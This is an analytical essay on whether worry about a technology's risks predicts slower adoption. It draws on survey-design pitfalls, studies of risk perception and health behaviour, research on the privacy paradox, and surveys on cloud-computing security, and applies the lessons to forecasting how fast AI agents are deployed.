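# Do stated safety concerns about AI predict slower deployment?

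## What would show that concern slows deployment?

People and organisations often say in surveys that a new technology worries them, and then start using it. Companies did this with cloud computing, households did it with internet-connected cameras and speakers, and both are now doing it with artificial intelligence. This makes it harder to forecast how fast AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction) will spread. The worry could be an early sign of caution, or it could be mere talk. It could also come from using the technology, in which case the heaviest users would worry most.

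### Terms and decision makers

A stated concern is a worry about a technology's risks that a person or organisation reports in a survey or public statement. Adoption is the decision to start using the technology, and deployment is putting a system into real use. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world settings, defines deployment in roughly the same way. Both the company that built a system and its customers can deploy it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, separates internal deployment, within an organisation, from external deployment, in products for customers or the public. An AI company can deploy a model internally while holding it back from sale.

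Restraint means refusing, delaying, narrowing or reversing a deployment because of its risks. Mitigation means going ahead with safeguards such as encryption, access limits or human approval. A hospital that fears an AI note-taking system will leak patient records shows restraint if it turns the system down, waits a year, allows it only in the billing office, or switches it off after a trial. Installing the system on every ward and requiring a doctor to approve each note would be mitigation.

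A survey that asks only whether a hospital uses AI misses most of the ways safety concerns can affect deployment. A worried hospital might confine the system to its billing office, or use it on every ward but have a doctor check its output. In either case it would answer yes, just as an unworried hospital would. The survey would detect a refusal to adopt, but it would detect a delay only if it took place before the hospital adopted. So even if worried and unworried hospitals adopt at the same rate, concern may have changed how the worried ones use AI.

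It also matters who is deciding. Individuals choose for themselves and live with the result. In an organisation that uses AI, the security officer who fills in the questionnaire may have little say over the purchase. The companies that develop AI decide when to release systems whose dangers they may have described in public, and they earn money by releasing them. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, while a "deployer" uses one under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. There is no good reason to assume that concern affects all these decisions in the same way, and findings about shoppers are weak evidence about AI developers.

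### Three tests

"Concern slows adoption" can mean at least three things: that worried firms have adopted less than unworried firms at one moment, that slower adoption follows when worry rises, or that worry causes the difference, so the same firms would have adopted sooner if they had been less worried. A single survey can establish only the first, and many surveys do not establish even that.

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 firms, 600 are worried about a technology and 400 are not. The surveyor counts the adopters today and a year later.

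| | Worried firms (600) | Unworried firms (400) | All firms (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted at the first survey | 240 (40%) | 200 (50%) | 440 (44%) |
| Adopted a year later | 360 (60%) | 280 (70%) | 640 (64%) |

In both years, the adoption rate is ten percentage points lower among worried firms than among unworried ones. The headline "most firms are worried, yet adoption jumped" would be accurate but would omit this gap, and most readers would take it to mean that worry made no difference. A headline saying that most adopters are worried would be equally accurate at the start, when worried firms make up 240 of the 440 adopters.

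If the worried firms had adopted at the same rate as the unworried ones, total adoption would have been 50% and 70% instead of 44% and 64%. So even if worry explains the whole ten-point gap between the two groups, it lowers total adoption by six points, because only 60% of firms worry. Over the same year, total adoption grew by twenty points, perhaps because of lower prices, a better product or fear of falling behind. Worry can therefore slow adoption at some firms while stronger factors increase it overall.

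The gap in pace looks a little different. Assume that no firm changed its mind about the risks or gave the technology up. Then 120 of the 360 worried firms that had held out adopted during the year, or 33%, against 80 of the 200 unworried holdouts, or 40%. (With the growth rate of total adoption in hand, a forecaster can also turn the gap into months of delay.)

The same headline is also consistent with worried firms adopting *more*. If 50% of the worried firms and 35% of the unworried ones adopt at first, then 70% and 55% later, the totals are again 44% and 64%, but the worried firms lead by fifteen points both times. Separate totals for worry and adoption leave the relation between them open, so only a table that crosses the two answers can show it.

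Even if a table of concern against deployment shows worried firms ten points behind, it does not show that the worry came before the decision. In the example, the share of worried firms never changed, so nobody can check whether a rise in worry preceded a slowdown. Checking that requires surveying the same people repeatedly.

In *Risk Perceptions and Their Relation to Risk Behavior*, Brewer, Weinstein and colleagues (2004) used one set of data to show how badly a single survey can mislead. They telephoned homeowners in three northeastern US counties with high rates of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, when a vaccine had just gone on sale and none of the participants had received it. They called again eighteen months later, and 745 people answered both times. Of those who in the first call thought they were likely to catch the disease, 10% had been vaccinated by the second, compared with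 2% of those who had thought it unlikely.

In the second round of calls alone, the relation was reversed. Only 22% of the vaccinated thought they would get Lyme disease, against 40% of the unvaccinated. The vaccine had made people less afraid, but a researcher with only those answers would have concluded that feeling at risk puts people off vaccination. The groups were small, with just 46 people vaccinated, and Brewer and colleagues call their findings correlational. But the same reversal can happen with technology. A firm that encrypts its data, deploys a system and then stops worrying will appear in a later survey as an unworried adopter. Enough such firms would produce the ten-point gap in the table even if worry had never delayed any firm.

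Protecting themselves does not always make people less worried. Johnson and Kim (2023), in *Cross-temporal relations of conditional risk perception measures with protective actions against COVID-19*, surveyed Americans in six rounds between February 2020 and April 2021. With some exceptions, mostly early in the pandemic, people who saw a higher risk in one round protected themselves more in the next, much as with the Lyme vaccine. But people who had protected themselves more also saw more risk later. Johnson and Kim suggest that people remained unsure whether masks, distancing and other precautions were working. A forecaster therefore cannot subtract a standard amount for the effect of behaviour on worry, because behaviour can raise worry as well as lower it.

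It is feasible to compare firms' concerns with their later use of AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) made a similar comparison for firms' plans, using a Census Bureau survey of American businesses. In early 2025, around 9% of firms expected to be using AI in six months, and roughly that share were using it at the end of June. A study of concern could record how worried each firm was in January and whether it was using AI in June.

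Even if worry comes before the decision, that doesn't show that it caused the decision, because something else may drive both. Firm size is the obvious candidate. Large firms have security departments to raise concerns, and they did report more worry about cloud security than small firms. They also have the money and staff to adopt early. The next table again has 600 worried firms and 440 adopters, but splits them by size.

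| | Worried firms that adopted | Unworried firms that adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 260 of 400 (65%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Small firms | 30 of 200 (15%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| All firms | 290 of 600 (48%) | 150 of 400 (38%) |

When all firms are compared without accounting for size, the worried firms are ahead on deployment by about ten points. They are ten points behind among both large firms and small firms, so the overall comparison has the wrong sign.

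Comparing similar firms accounts only for the differences that researchers have measured, which may leave out things like how ambitious the managers are. The most convincing evidence would come from an experiment that gave a credible warning to a randomly chosen half of the firms and then tracked how quickly both halves deployed AI. If that isn't possible, a researcher might use an outside event, such as a data breach at one supplier, that frightened some firms but didn't affect similar ones.

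### Why the worried may adopt more

The idea that experience breeds concern has a long history in research on business innovation. Economists have asked firms for decades what hinders their innovation and have found, puzzlingly, that the most innovative firms reported the most obstacles.

*What Hampers Innovation?* (D'Este, Iammarino and colleagues, 2012) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of barrier. Deterring barriers keep a firm from starting to innovate, while revealed barriers are those a firm notices because it has started. For example, a company on its fifth attempt at a new product knows more about how hard it is to find engineers than a company that has never tried.

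D'Este and colleagues studied 12,024 British firms using an official survey covering 2002 to 2004. The survey asked about seven innovation activities, such as in-house research, buying new machinery and training staff, and about eleven possible barriers. Among firms with none of the seven activities, 30.7% rated at least one cost barrier as highly important, compared with 29.0% of firms with one or two activities, 36.6% of those with three or four, and 42.8% of those with five to seven. D'Este and colleagues interpret the slightly higher share among firms with no activities than among those with one or two as a sign that barriers deterred some firms from innovating. They attribute the rise among more active firms to experience with innovation.

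The pattern for costs held after D'Este and colleagues controlled for firm size, sector, region and a few other characteristics. Market barriers (established competitors and uncertain demand) showed a different pattern. Among inactive firms, 19.0% rated one of these barriers as highly important, compared with 15.3% of firms with one or two activities and 19.7% of the most active firms. With the same controls, the most active firms were no more likely than inactive ones to rate market barriers as highly important. D'Este and colleagues conclude that market barriers are an especially strong deterrent. The deterrent effect of knowledge barriers, such as a lack of qualified staff, was too weak to distinguish from chance. The balance between deterrence and experience evidently varies by obstacle, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same for every worry about AI.

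Another reason obstacles seem to go with success in raw figures is that many firms have no wish to innovate. A village bakery that is content with its bread does no research and reports no obstacles to research. Thousands of such firms in a sample would make inactivity seem to go with a lack of barriers. The same would happen in a survey about AI, because a firm with no use for AI has little cause to worry about it and would count as both unworried and a non-adopter.

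To correct for this, D'Este and colleagues removed 3,126 firms that described themselves as inactive in innovation and reported none of the eleven barriers. About 60% of these firms had said that market conditions gave them no need to innovate. The researchers called the remaining 12,024 firms "potential innovators".

An earlier working paper on the same survey, *What hampers innovation?* (D'Este, Iammarino and colleagues, 2008), illustrates how much such a correction can change the result. It compares innovators, which had introduced a new product or process, with non-innovators, which had not. Before any correction, 36% of innovators rated a cost barrier as highly important, against 21% of non-innovators. The paper then sets aside 3,595 non-innovators that had reported no barriers and divides the rest into two groups. The share was 41% in the group it calls "barrier related" and 26% in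 the other. For the two groups combined it was about 35%, so setting aside the firms that reported no barriers reduces the gap with innovators from 15 percentage points to about one.

Some of this was bound to happen, as the authors acknowledge. Every firm that left the sample had reported no barriers, so the share reporting them among the remaining non-innovators had to rise. The "barrier related" group has a similar problem. Many of its firms had named constraints as their reason for not innovating, so it is not very surprising that they rate constraints as important. The correction is a strong reason to distrust the raw finding that obstacles and innovation go together, but it is weaker evidence that obstacles stopped any firm from innovating. A better filter would use a separate question, with no mention of barriers, to ask firms whether they wanted to innovate.

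Later researchers found much the same thing elsewhere. Hölzl and Janger (2012), in *Innovation Barriers across Firms and Countries*, found that among non-innovating firms in 18 European countries, those interested in innovating were much more likely to perceive barriers than those that were not. They too identified the interested firms from their answers about barriers, so the same doubt applies. Pellegrino and Savona (2013), in *Is Money All?*, followed British firms through four rounds of the survey between 2002 and 2010. They note that studies that leave out firms unwilling to innovate tend to find, as one would expect, that obstacles reduce innovation. In their own data, weak demand and market conditions did as much as lack of finance to make firms fail at innovating.

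The 2012 study, by contrast, used answers from one round. D'Este and colleagues acknowledge that experiencing obstacles may affect innovation and vice versa, and that they lacked suitable data to separate the two effects. They doubt that this changes the direction of their findings, but the direction did change in the Lyme vaccine study, which is a reason to be less sure.

Innovation is also broader than adopting a technology that someone else sells. *Impediments to Advanced Technology Adoption for Canadian Manufacturers* (Baldwin and Lin, 2001) addresses the narrower question of adoption. Baldwin and Lin expected non-users of advanced manufacturing technology to report more impediments than users, but found the opposite. They attribute this to firms learning by running into problems and solving them, and they warn against treating the impediments reported in such surveys as insurmountable.

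None of the eleven barriers in the British survey concerned security, privacy or physical safety. They covered economic risk, the costs of innovation and finance, qualified staff, information, established competitors, uncertain demand, and British and European regulation. So the mechanism carries over to AI but the percentages do not. A worry about safety might well deter more than a worry about cost, because a manager can read about an accident in the newspaper without having used the system. It might instead come mostly from experience with the system, and the British data cannot show which is the case.

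### How the survey shapes the answer

Most concern surveys ask people to tick items on a list, which limits what they can report. In the British survey, 772 firms said that constraints had kept them from innovating but ticked none of the eleven barriers listed. D'Este and colleagues excluded these firms as inconsistent, though they acknowledged that the list may have lacked the right item. Lists can also prompt answers. If "security" is listed, some firms will tick it that would never have raised it themselves. Counts from a prompted list are therefore not comparable with counts from an open question.

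The wording of the question matters at least as much. The British questionnaire asked, in a single sentence, how far each factor had constrained a firm's innovation or influenced a decision not to innovate. The answers therefore combined revealed and deterring barriers, which the researchers then had to separate. Hölzl and Janger repeat a related suspicion from earlier work that such questions lead firms to report problems they have already overcome.

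Questions about future risk are also ambiguous, because people may or may not take their planned precautions into account. Brewer and colleagues imagine two women who both call their risk of Lyme disease low, one because she plans to use tick repellent and the other because she doesn't know there are ticks in her neighbourhood. They give the same answer despite having very different levels of interest in protection. Asking how likely the disease is *if they change nothing* would distinguish them. A survey about AI could likewise ask how worried a firm would be about deploying an agent without human approval, and then with it. Asking only "How concerned are you about AI?" doesn't distinguish firms that have safeguards ready from firms that have never considered the matter.

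Adoption figures are no more reliable than concern figures. In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau stopped asking businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%. It attributes the increase to uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had missed, and finds no matching surge in actual use. Someone comparing those two rates with a steady level of concern could have wrongly concluded that firms were disregarding their concerns.

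Survey samples may also be unrepresentative. The European innovation surveys leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are the great majority of firms. In the British round that D'Este and colleagues used, 58% of the firms approached replied, and the other 42% may well differ from those that did. People also drop out of repeated surveys. Johnson and Kim began with 2,004 participants and had 866 in their fifth round.

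*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts AI use at 18% of American firms around the end of 2025, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firm size explains much of the difference. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI, while the overall rate stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. A poll of executives at big companies will therefore find high adoption, and also a lot of worry if big companies worry more. The share of worried executives in such a poll isn't comparable to the adoption rate for all firms, because the two figures cover different populations.

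Funding is the last thing to check. The company that pays for a vendor survey sells a product related to the answers. A seller of security software benefits if many firms report being worried, and a seller of AI benefits if many report adopting it. Either company can favor the result it wants without inventing data, through its choice of answer options, wording, sample and headline. A study with outside funding can still be useful. SmithKline Beecham, the maker of the Lyme vaccine, funded the work of Brewer and colleagues, who disclosed the grant and reported their questions, response rates and results for each group. Readers need the same details from a vendor survey, above all the adoption rates of both worried and unworried firms.

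## How often does worry about a risk change what people do?

The most convincing test for firms would be to warn a random half of them about a risk and compare what the two halves deploy. Psychologists have run many experiments of this kind on individuals, mostly about health risks, and found that worry changes behaviour, usually by a small amount. They also learned something about when the effect is larger and when it disappears.

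### Experiments on worry and intention

The meta-analysis *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) pools the results of only those experiments that succeeded in making people take a risk more seriously. The experiments could do this by raising people's estimate of how likely or how severe the harm was, by frightening them, or by making them expect to feel bad later.

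According to many theories, worry affects behaviour by changing what people intend to do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, tested the link from intentions to behaviour. They pooled 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened people's intentions and then measured what those people did.

Both reviews report effects as *d*, the difference between the treated and control groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). The table's last column converts each *d* into the share of treated people who score above the control group's average, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, that share would be 50%.

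| What the experimenters raised | What they measured | Comparisons | *d* | Treated people above the control average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Intention | 217 | 0.31 | 62% |
| Perceived risk | Behaviour | 93 | 0.23 | 59% |
| Intention | Intention | 47 | 0.66 | 75% |
| Intention | Behaviour | 47 | 0.36 | 64% |

An effect of 0.23 is small, but it can matter. If 20% of people would take some precaution without a warning, worry with an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 27%, and the other 73% would still not take the precaution.

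In both reviews, behaviour changed less than intention, and the size of the gap seems to depend on the behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, describe a later meta-analysis of 11 experiments on physical activity, in which the effect was 0.45 on intention but only 0.15 on behaviour. In another, of 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, the effects were 0.64 and 0.41. Webb and Sheeran found larger effects on behaviour when people had more control over it and when the follow-up lasted less than about twelve weeks, and smaller effects for behaviour that easily becomes a habit.

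Even the 0.36 may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments that had barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07), and behaviour still changed (*d* = 0.20). Another effect of those programmes, such as greater confidence, probably caused this, and it may also have contributed to the behaviour change in the 47 experiments that did change intentions.

Worry had the most effect on people who thought they could do something about the risk. When experimenters also convinced people that a precaution would work and that they could take it, Sheeran, Harris and Epton found effects of 0.98 on intention and 0.45 on behaviour. This matters for technology, where people often feel they have little choice. Someone who believes advertisers already have all her data has little reason to turn down one more app, however much she worries.

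### Worry in surveys and worry from warnings

Forecasters usually have survey answers and no experiment, so they also need to know how strongly worry correlates with behaviour. *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Risk Perception and Health Behavior* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) measured this correlation for adult vaccination, using 34 studies with 15,988 participants. Twenty-five of the studies were about flu, and the others included the Lyme vaccine study from the previous section.

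People who thought they were likely to catch the disease were more likely to have been vaccinated, with a correlation of 0.26 across 12 studies. The correlation was 0.24 for people who thought their bodies were especially vulnerable to illness (5 studies) and 0.16 for those who thought the disease was severe (32 studies). A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

These correlations look small, so Brewer and colleagues translated a correlation of 0.28, from studies with better questions, into vaccination rates. If half of all people get the vaccine and half see a high risk, 64% of those who see a high risk get vaccinated, compared with 36% of those who see a low one. Under these assumptions, the gap in percentage points is the correlation times 100, so the weaker correlation for severity, 0.16, would mean 58% compared with 42%.

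A difference that large would be very useful to a forecaster, but it does not show how much worry affects vaccination. None of the 34 studies was an experiment, and 28 asked about risk and vaccination at the same time. The six that asked about risk first found a slightly stronger correlation between perceived likelihood and vaccination (0.29 against 0.24), so it is less likely that people were just justifying what they had already done. But many people get a flu vaccine every year, and last year's decision may shape this year's beliefs. Brewer and colleagues therefore suggest that first-time vaccination against other diseases may be a better guide to causation. The correlations for those vaccines were lower, at 0.22 for likelihood and 0.07 for severity. Adopting a new technology is also a first-time decision, so the lower figures are probably the better comparison.

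Experiments give even smaller effects. In experiments that raised perceived risk, Sheeran, Harris and Epton found an effect on vaccination of *d* = 0.33, whereas a correlation of 0.26 is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.54. But many warnings do not raise perceived risk. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* (Parsons, Newby and French, 2018) pooled randomised trials of vaccination messages, whether or not the messages had raised perceived risk. The messages had only a slight effect on how seriously people took the risk and no detectable effect on vaccination (*d* = 0.043).

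The three figures are useful for different predictions. A forecaster can use the correlation, whatever its cause, to predict which people in a survey will hold back. The experimental figure of 0.33 is relevant to predicting what would happen if people became more worried. The figure near zero is relevant to predicting whether publishing another warning will slow anything down.

Each of these studies concerns one specific worry and one act that reduces it. Psychologists have also studied more broadly how behaviour relates to attitudes, meaning overall judgements of something as good or bad. They use the term "attitude-behaviour gap" for cases where people don't act as their stated attitudes would suggest. In six meta-analyses that Conner and Norman summarise, attitudes had a correlation of 0.30 with later behaviour across 426 studies. Intentions had a higher correlation, 0.42 across 465 studies.

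Much of the correlation between people's attitudes or intentions and their later behaviour comes from people who keep doing what they already do. Someone who cycles to work probably likes cycling and will probably cycle next month, so her attitude adds little to a forecast that already includes her habit. When researchers took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.14 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. Anyone using concern to predict adoption should first check how well they could predict it just from knowing who used the technology last year. Concern would presumably predict less than attitudes do, because it leaves out the benefits.

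### The privacy paradox

In technology, researchers have looked for the attitude-behaviour gap most often in privacy. The privacy paradox is the apparent contradiction between people's stated concern for their privacy and their readiness to give up personal information. Norberg, Horne and Horne found in *The Privacy Paradox* (2007) that people disclosed more when someone asked than they had earlier said they would.

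*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reviews several other well-known examples. In an early online shopping experiment, participants disclosed the same amount about themselves whether their concern for privacy was high or low. In another study, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their name and address for a loyalty card.

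About 90% of the loyalty card respondents were concerned and about 90% were willing, so at least 80% must have been both. Concern therefore did not stop most people, but these totals don't show whether the few unconcerned respondents were willing more often. The shopping experiment is better evidence because it compared concerned and unconcerned people.

Studies that ask people to put a price on privacy also leave it unclear how much they care about it. Cofone describes one in which people wanted more than five times as much money to make their information public as they would pay to keep it private. The ratio for other goods is typically about three. In a related survey about targeted advertising, most people in one group would not pay a dollar to avoid it, while most in another would not accept a dollar to allow it. A researcher could report that people hardly value privacy or that they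 value it a good deal, depending on which question she asked.

The best-known field experiment took place when MIT gave its students access to digital wallets for bitcoin. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, used the launch, which involved thousands of students, to test how privacy preferences fared in a real choice. They listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which wallet students picked, often against the preferences they had stated. Students also gave up private data for small incentives, for convenience, or after reading reassuring but irrelevant information. Telling them more about the privacy trade-offs did not make their choices match their preferences any better. (The journal article is new, but the experiment is not. A first version appeared in 2017, so the two are not independent confirmations.)

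*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) also found that small inconveniences matter. The researchers randomised the banners that ask web users to accept tracking cookies. With a neutral design, users accepted all cookies more than half the time. When some options took extra clicks to reach, users shifted strongly towards the easier ones, and many closed the banner without choosing. A question about general concern is unlikely to predict a decision well if one more click can change it.

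Single experiments can mislead, though, because surprising results attract attention. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar, 2017) is a meta-analysis of 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. Concern about privacy did not predict whether people used social networks, which fits the privacy paradox. But more concerned people used other online services less, shared less information and took more steps to protect themselves.

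Concern seems to have affected how people used social networks but not whether they joined. This may be because a social network has no good substitute if all of someone's friends are on it, whereas a worried shopper can go to a different website or a physical shop. A forecaster who counted only accounts would have found no effect of concern and missed the people who posted less or changed their settings. However, the studies are mostly correlational, and some of the people who shared less may have been less interested in sharing to begin with.

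Researchers have studied the causes of privacy concern more than its consequences. *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, a newer meta-analysis of 305 papers, identified 24 possible causes and only seven consequences.

Daniel Solove, a legal scholar, denies that the privacy paradox exists. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), he argues that researchers have compared a general attitude towards privacy with something different, a decision about particular information in a particular setting. A woman may care a lot about privacy and still tell a supermarket what kind of coffee she buys, because she sees little harm in it. Her behaviour would contradict her attitude only if caring about privacy meant refusing every request for information.

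Solove is right about many of the experiments. His reply works less well against Norberg, Horne and Horne, who asked people about disclosing information and then observed them disclosing it. His reply explains why the shopper is not a hypocrite, but it does not help a forecaster much, because if general concern is consistent with almost any specific choice, a survey of general concern is a poor guide to what people will choose.

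### Why worried people go ahead

People who worry about a technology may still adopt it because they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. If a man thinks an app has a 2% chance of losing him $500, his expected loss is $10. He may worry about that and still be right to use the app if it saves him an hour a week. Other things can also weaken the connection between worry and behaviour.

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein attributed much of the gap between attitudes and behaviour to mismatched measurement. According to their principle of compatibility, an attitude predicts an act well only if the survey question specifies the same action, target, setting and time as the act. For example, in *Variables That Moderate the Attitude-Behavior Relation*, Davidson and Jaccard (1979) asked married women about contraception and then recorded who used the pill over the next two years. Pill use had a correlation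 of 0.08 with the women's attitude to birth control in general, but 0.57 with their attitude to using the pill in the next two years.

The vaccination studies show the same pattern, but more weakly. Brewer and colleagues scored each study's questions on features such as whether they covered the respondent's own risk, the right disease and a definite period. Perceived likelihood had a correlation with vaccination of 0.28 with better questions and 0.23 with worse ones, while perceived severity had correlations of 0.20 and 0.11. The question "Are you concerned about AI?" would score badly on nearly all of these features. A question closer to the decision would be "Are you worried about letting an AI agent send emails from your own account this year?"

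Even a specific question can fail to predict behaviour if people change their answer before they make the decision. Conner and Norman report that, in one study, intentions that stayed stable correlated 0.60 with behaviour, while less stable ones correlated 0.27. People also act more consistently on attitudes that matter to them. Many survey respondents have never thought about AI agents before the survey, and their answers may change before they have to decide.

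Feelings about a technology can also change how risky it seems. Paul Slovic, Melissa Finucane and colleagues named this the affect heuristic, in which people use their overall feeling about something to judge both its risks and its benefits. Risky activities often have large benefits, but people tend to rate whatever they see as beneficial as less risky. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested whether feelings explain this by giving participants information about only the benefits, or only the risks, of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, although they had learned nothing new about them. The link between high benefit and low risk also became stronger when people had to answer quickly.

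If people who like a technology both use it more and see less danger in it, surveys will show that worried people use it less, even if worry has stopped nobody from using it. Revealed barriers, the obstacles that users report because they have run into them, bias the correlation in the opposite direction. The two biases may partly cancel out, so a correlation near zero does not prove that worry is irrelevant. Because of the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a technology's risks by how much one likes it, worry may also fade as products improve, even if they are no safer.

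Feelings seem to matter more for behaviour than considered judgements do. In research that Conner and Norman review, people's views on how pleasant something was correlated at 0.30 with what they did, compared with 0.19 for their views on whether it was useful or healthy. The difference remained when researchers accounted for past behaviour. A person may sincerely judge a voice assistant to be a privacy risk and still use it every day because she enjoys it.

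Timing is also part of the explanation. A new service is useful today, while any harm may come years later. The economist Alessandro Acquisti has argued that people give too much weight to immediate gratification, so they disclose information now even though they would prefer to protect it in the long run. Cofone points out that uncertainty could lead a reasonable person to do the same. If nobody can say how likely a data breach is or how much harm it would do, people may give it less weight than the certain nuisance of reading a privacy policy.

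Cofone ran an online experiment with 357 people in the United States to distinguish between the two explanations. Participants could have a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they did not. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more information about the website. All the vouchers arrived on the same day, regardless of when people chose. In one group, waiting reduced the value of either voucher by a dollar, while in another, choosing immediately did.

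Cofone's test assumes that people who know they give in to temptation will want to commit themselves in advance, like a gambler who leaves his credit cards at home, while people who are unsure of the risks will want to keep their options open and may even pay to do so. Participants favoured flexibility, and Cofone concluded that uncertainty explains their behaviour better than temptation. The test is clever, but it involved only a name and a coffee order, which are among the least sensitive kinds of personal information, and people may not decide the same way about medical records.

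The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If worried people go ahead mainly because they are uncertain, clear evidence of harm should make many of them stop, and their present behaviour is partly a decision to wait and see. If they go ahead because of temptation, better information will not help much. The MIT experiment seems to count against Cofone's explanation, since extra information made no difference to the students. But learning about the trade-offs between wallets would not have told them how likely they were to come to harm, so they may have remained uncertain.

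Finally, the harm may fall on someone else. In the MIT experiment, Athey and colleagues asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some of the students a free pizza in return. The offer sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The friends bore the risk without having agreed to it. When someone uploads a colleague's message to a chatbot, the colleague bears a similar risk.

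People may still act on risks to others. In the vaccination studies, perceived likelihood of illness correlated only 0.07 with vaccination among doctors, nurses and other medical staff, compared with 0.42 among people who were ill or at high risk. Brewer and colleagues suggest that medical staff may get vaccinated mainly to avoid infecting patients. The survey questions were about the danger to the staff themselves, so they would not have measured this motive. It is therefore worth asking people separately about risks to themselves and to others, and checking who would bear the consequences of each.

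### What does not carry over to organisations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people deciding for themselves. Brewer and colleagues excluded childhood vaccination because a parent judges the risk on behalf of someone else. A manager who buys software for 5,000 employees is much further from the situation they studied, so applying an effect of 0.23, or a gap of 28 percentage points, to companies would be a mistake.

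Another explanation Brewer and colleagues give for the low correlation among medical staff is that some employers required vaccination or offered it at work. When the employer makes the decision, an employee's own worry doesn't predict much. The same would be true of an office worker who distrusts an AI system her company has told everyone to use, or one who would happily use a system her company has blocked.

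An organisation may act on worry either more or less reliably than an individual does. People's intentions weaken over time, but a rule that the security team must approve every new system stays in force after the scare that prompted it. However, if the sales department gets the benefits of a system while the security team gets the blame when it fails, the outcome will depend on which of them has more influence. Psychological experiments on individuals don't measure this. They also don't show whether a committee is less prone to the affect heuristic than its members are, and a group of enthusiasts could easily be more prone to it.

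The lessons about measurement are more likely to carry over. A survey of firms, too, should ask about a specific deployment, what the firm was already using, and whether the respondent has any say in the decision. It should ask about safeguards as well as purchases, because in the privacy studies concern affected people's use of safeguards even when it did not keep them off a service.

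## Did security worries slow the move to cloud computing?

Companies have reported worries about cloud computing since at least 2008, so we now have a long record of what they did next. In cloud computing, a company rents storage, software or computing power from a supplier and uses it over the internet, instead of buying and running its own machines. Its data sit on computers that someone else controls, so security was an obvious worry from the start.

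### Early surveys

In 2008, the market research firm IDC surveyed 244 IT executives and their colleagues in other departments about cloud computing. They ranked security as the top challenge, followed by performance and availability, according to *IT Cloud Services User Survey, pt.2*. Fears that systems would be hard to bring back in-house and that regulations forbade the move ranked lower. IDC repeated the survey in 2009 with 263 people, and security led again, according to CRN's *IDC: Challenges Still Loom Over Cloud Services*. The worry that the cloud would cost more than the alternative rose from sixth to fourth.

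In 2010 ISACA, a professional association, surveyed 1,809 American IT professionals. Nearly half thought the risks of the cloud outweighed its benefits, according to Security Today's *Survey* (2010), and only 10% said their organisations planned to use it for mission-critical work. In June of that year IDC's chief analyst, Frank Gens, summed up another survey by saying "the worries outweigh the benefits right now", according to Network Computing's *IDC Survey* (2010).

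IDC nevertheless expected spending on cloud services to grow faster than traditional IT spending and reach $44.2 billion by 2013. Gens had taken the 2009 answers as a call for suppliers to guarantee specific service levels in their contracts. If he was right, the worries were largely requests for improvements, and spending can grow quickly even while customers want improvements.

*Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption*, from another research firm, Forrester, connects worry more directly with adoption. Forrester surveyed more than 2,200 technology decision-makers in Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US in the third quarter of 2009. Among respondents from large companies, 49% gave security and privacy as their top reason for not using cloud computing, as did 51% of those from small and medium-sized companies.

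The press release doesn't make clear whose answers the percentages cover, so they may not show that security was keeping half of all companies out of the cloud. The release refers to "survey respondents", but it introduces the figures as the reasons of firms that were not interested in one particular service, renting virtual servers and paying by use. (A virtual server is a portion of a physical machine that works like a separate computer.) If only the uninterested firms answered, the share of all firms that cited security is lower than 49%. For example, if 60% of firms were uninterested, 49% of them would be 29% of the whole sample.

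The service was also narrow, so a firm that had never rented a virtual server might still have had its email in the cloud. Only 3% of the large companies and 4% of the smaller ones used the service, which left very few users to compare with the non-users. The survey is consistent with security worries having deterred many firms. But cost and the immaturity of the technology were also among the leading reasons, so some firms that gave security as their main reason would probably not have used the service even without that worry.

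### Worry among users and non-users

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked both users and non-users of cloud services what limited their use. Its survey covers firms with at least ten employees, 19% of which used cloud services in early 2014, according to Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by one out of every five enterprises* (2014). Among non-users, the most common obstacle was not knowing enough about the cloud (42%), followed by the risk of a security breach (37%). A similar share of users, 39%, said this risk limited their further use, according to Interoperable Europe's *Security risks limits growth of cloud services* (2014).

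The two questions differ, because firms already using the cloud can only say what stops them from using it more. Still, firms outside the cloud were not more worried about security than firms using it. For many firms, security seems to have been a revealed barrier, one they noticed because they had started using the cloud.

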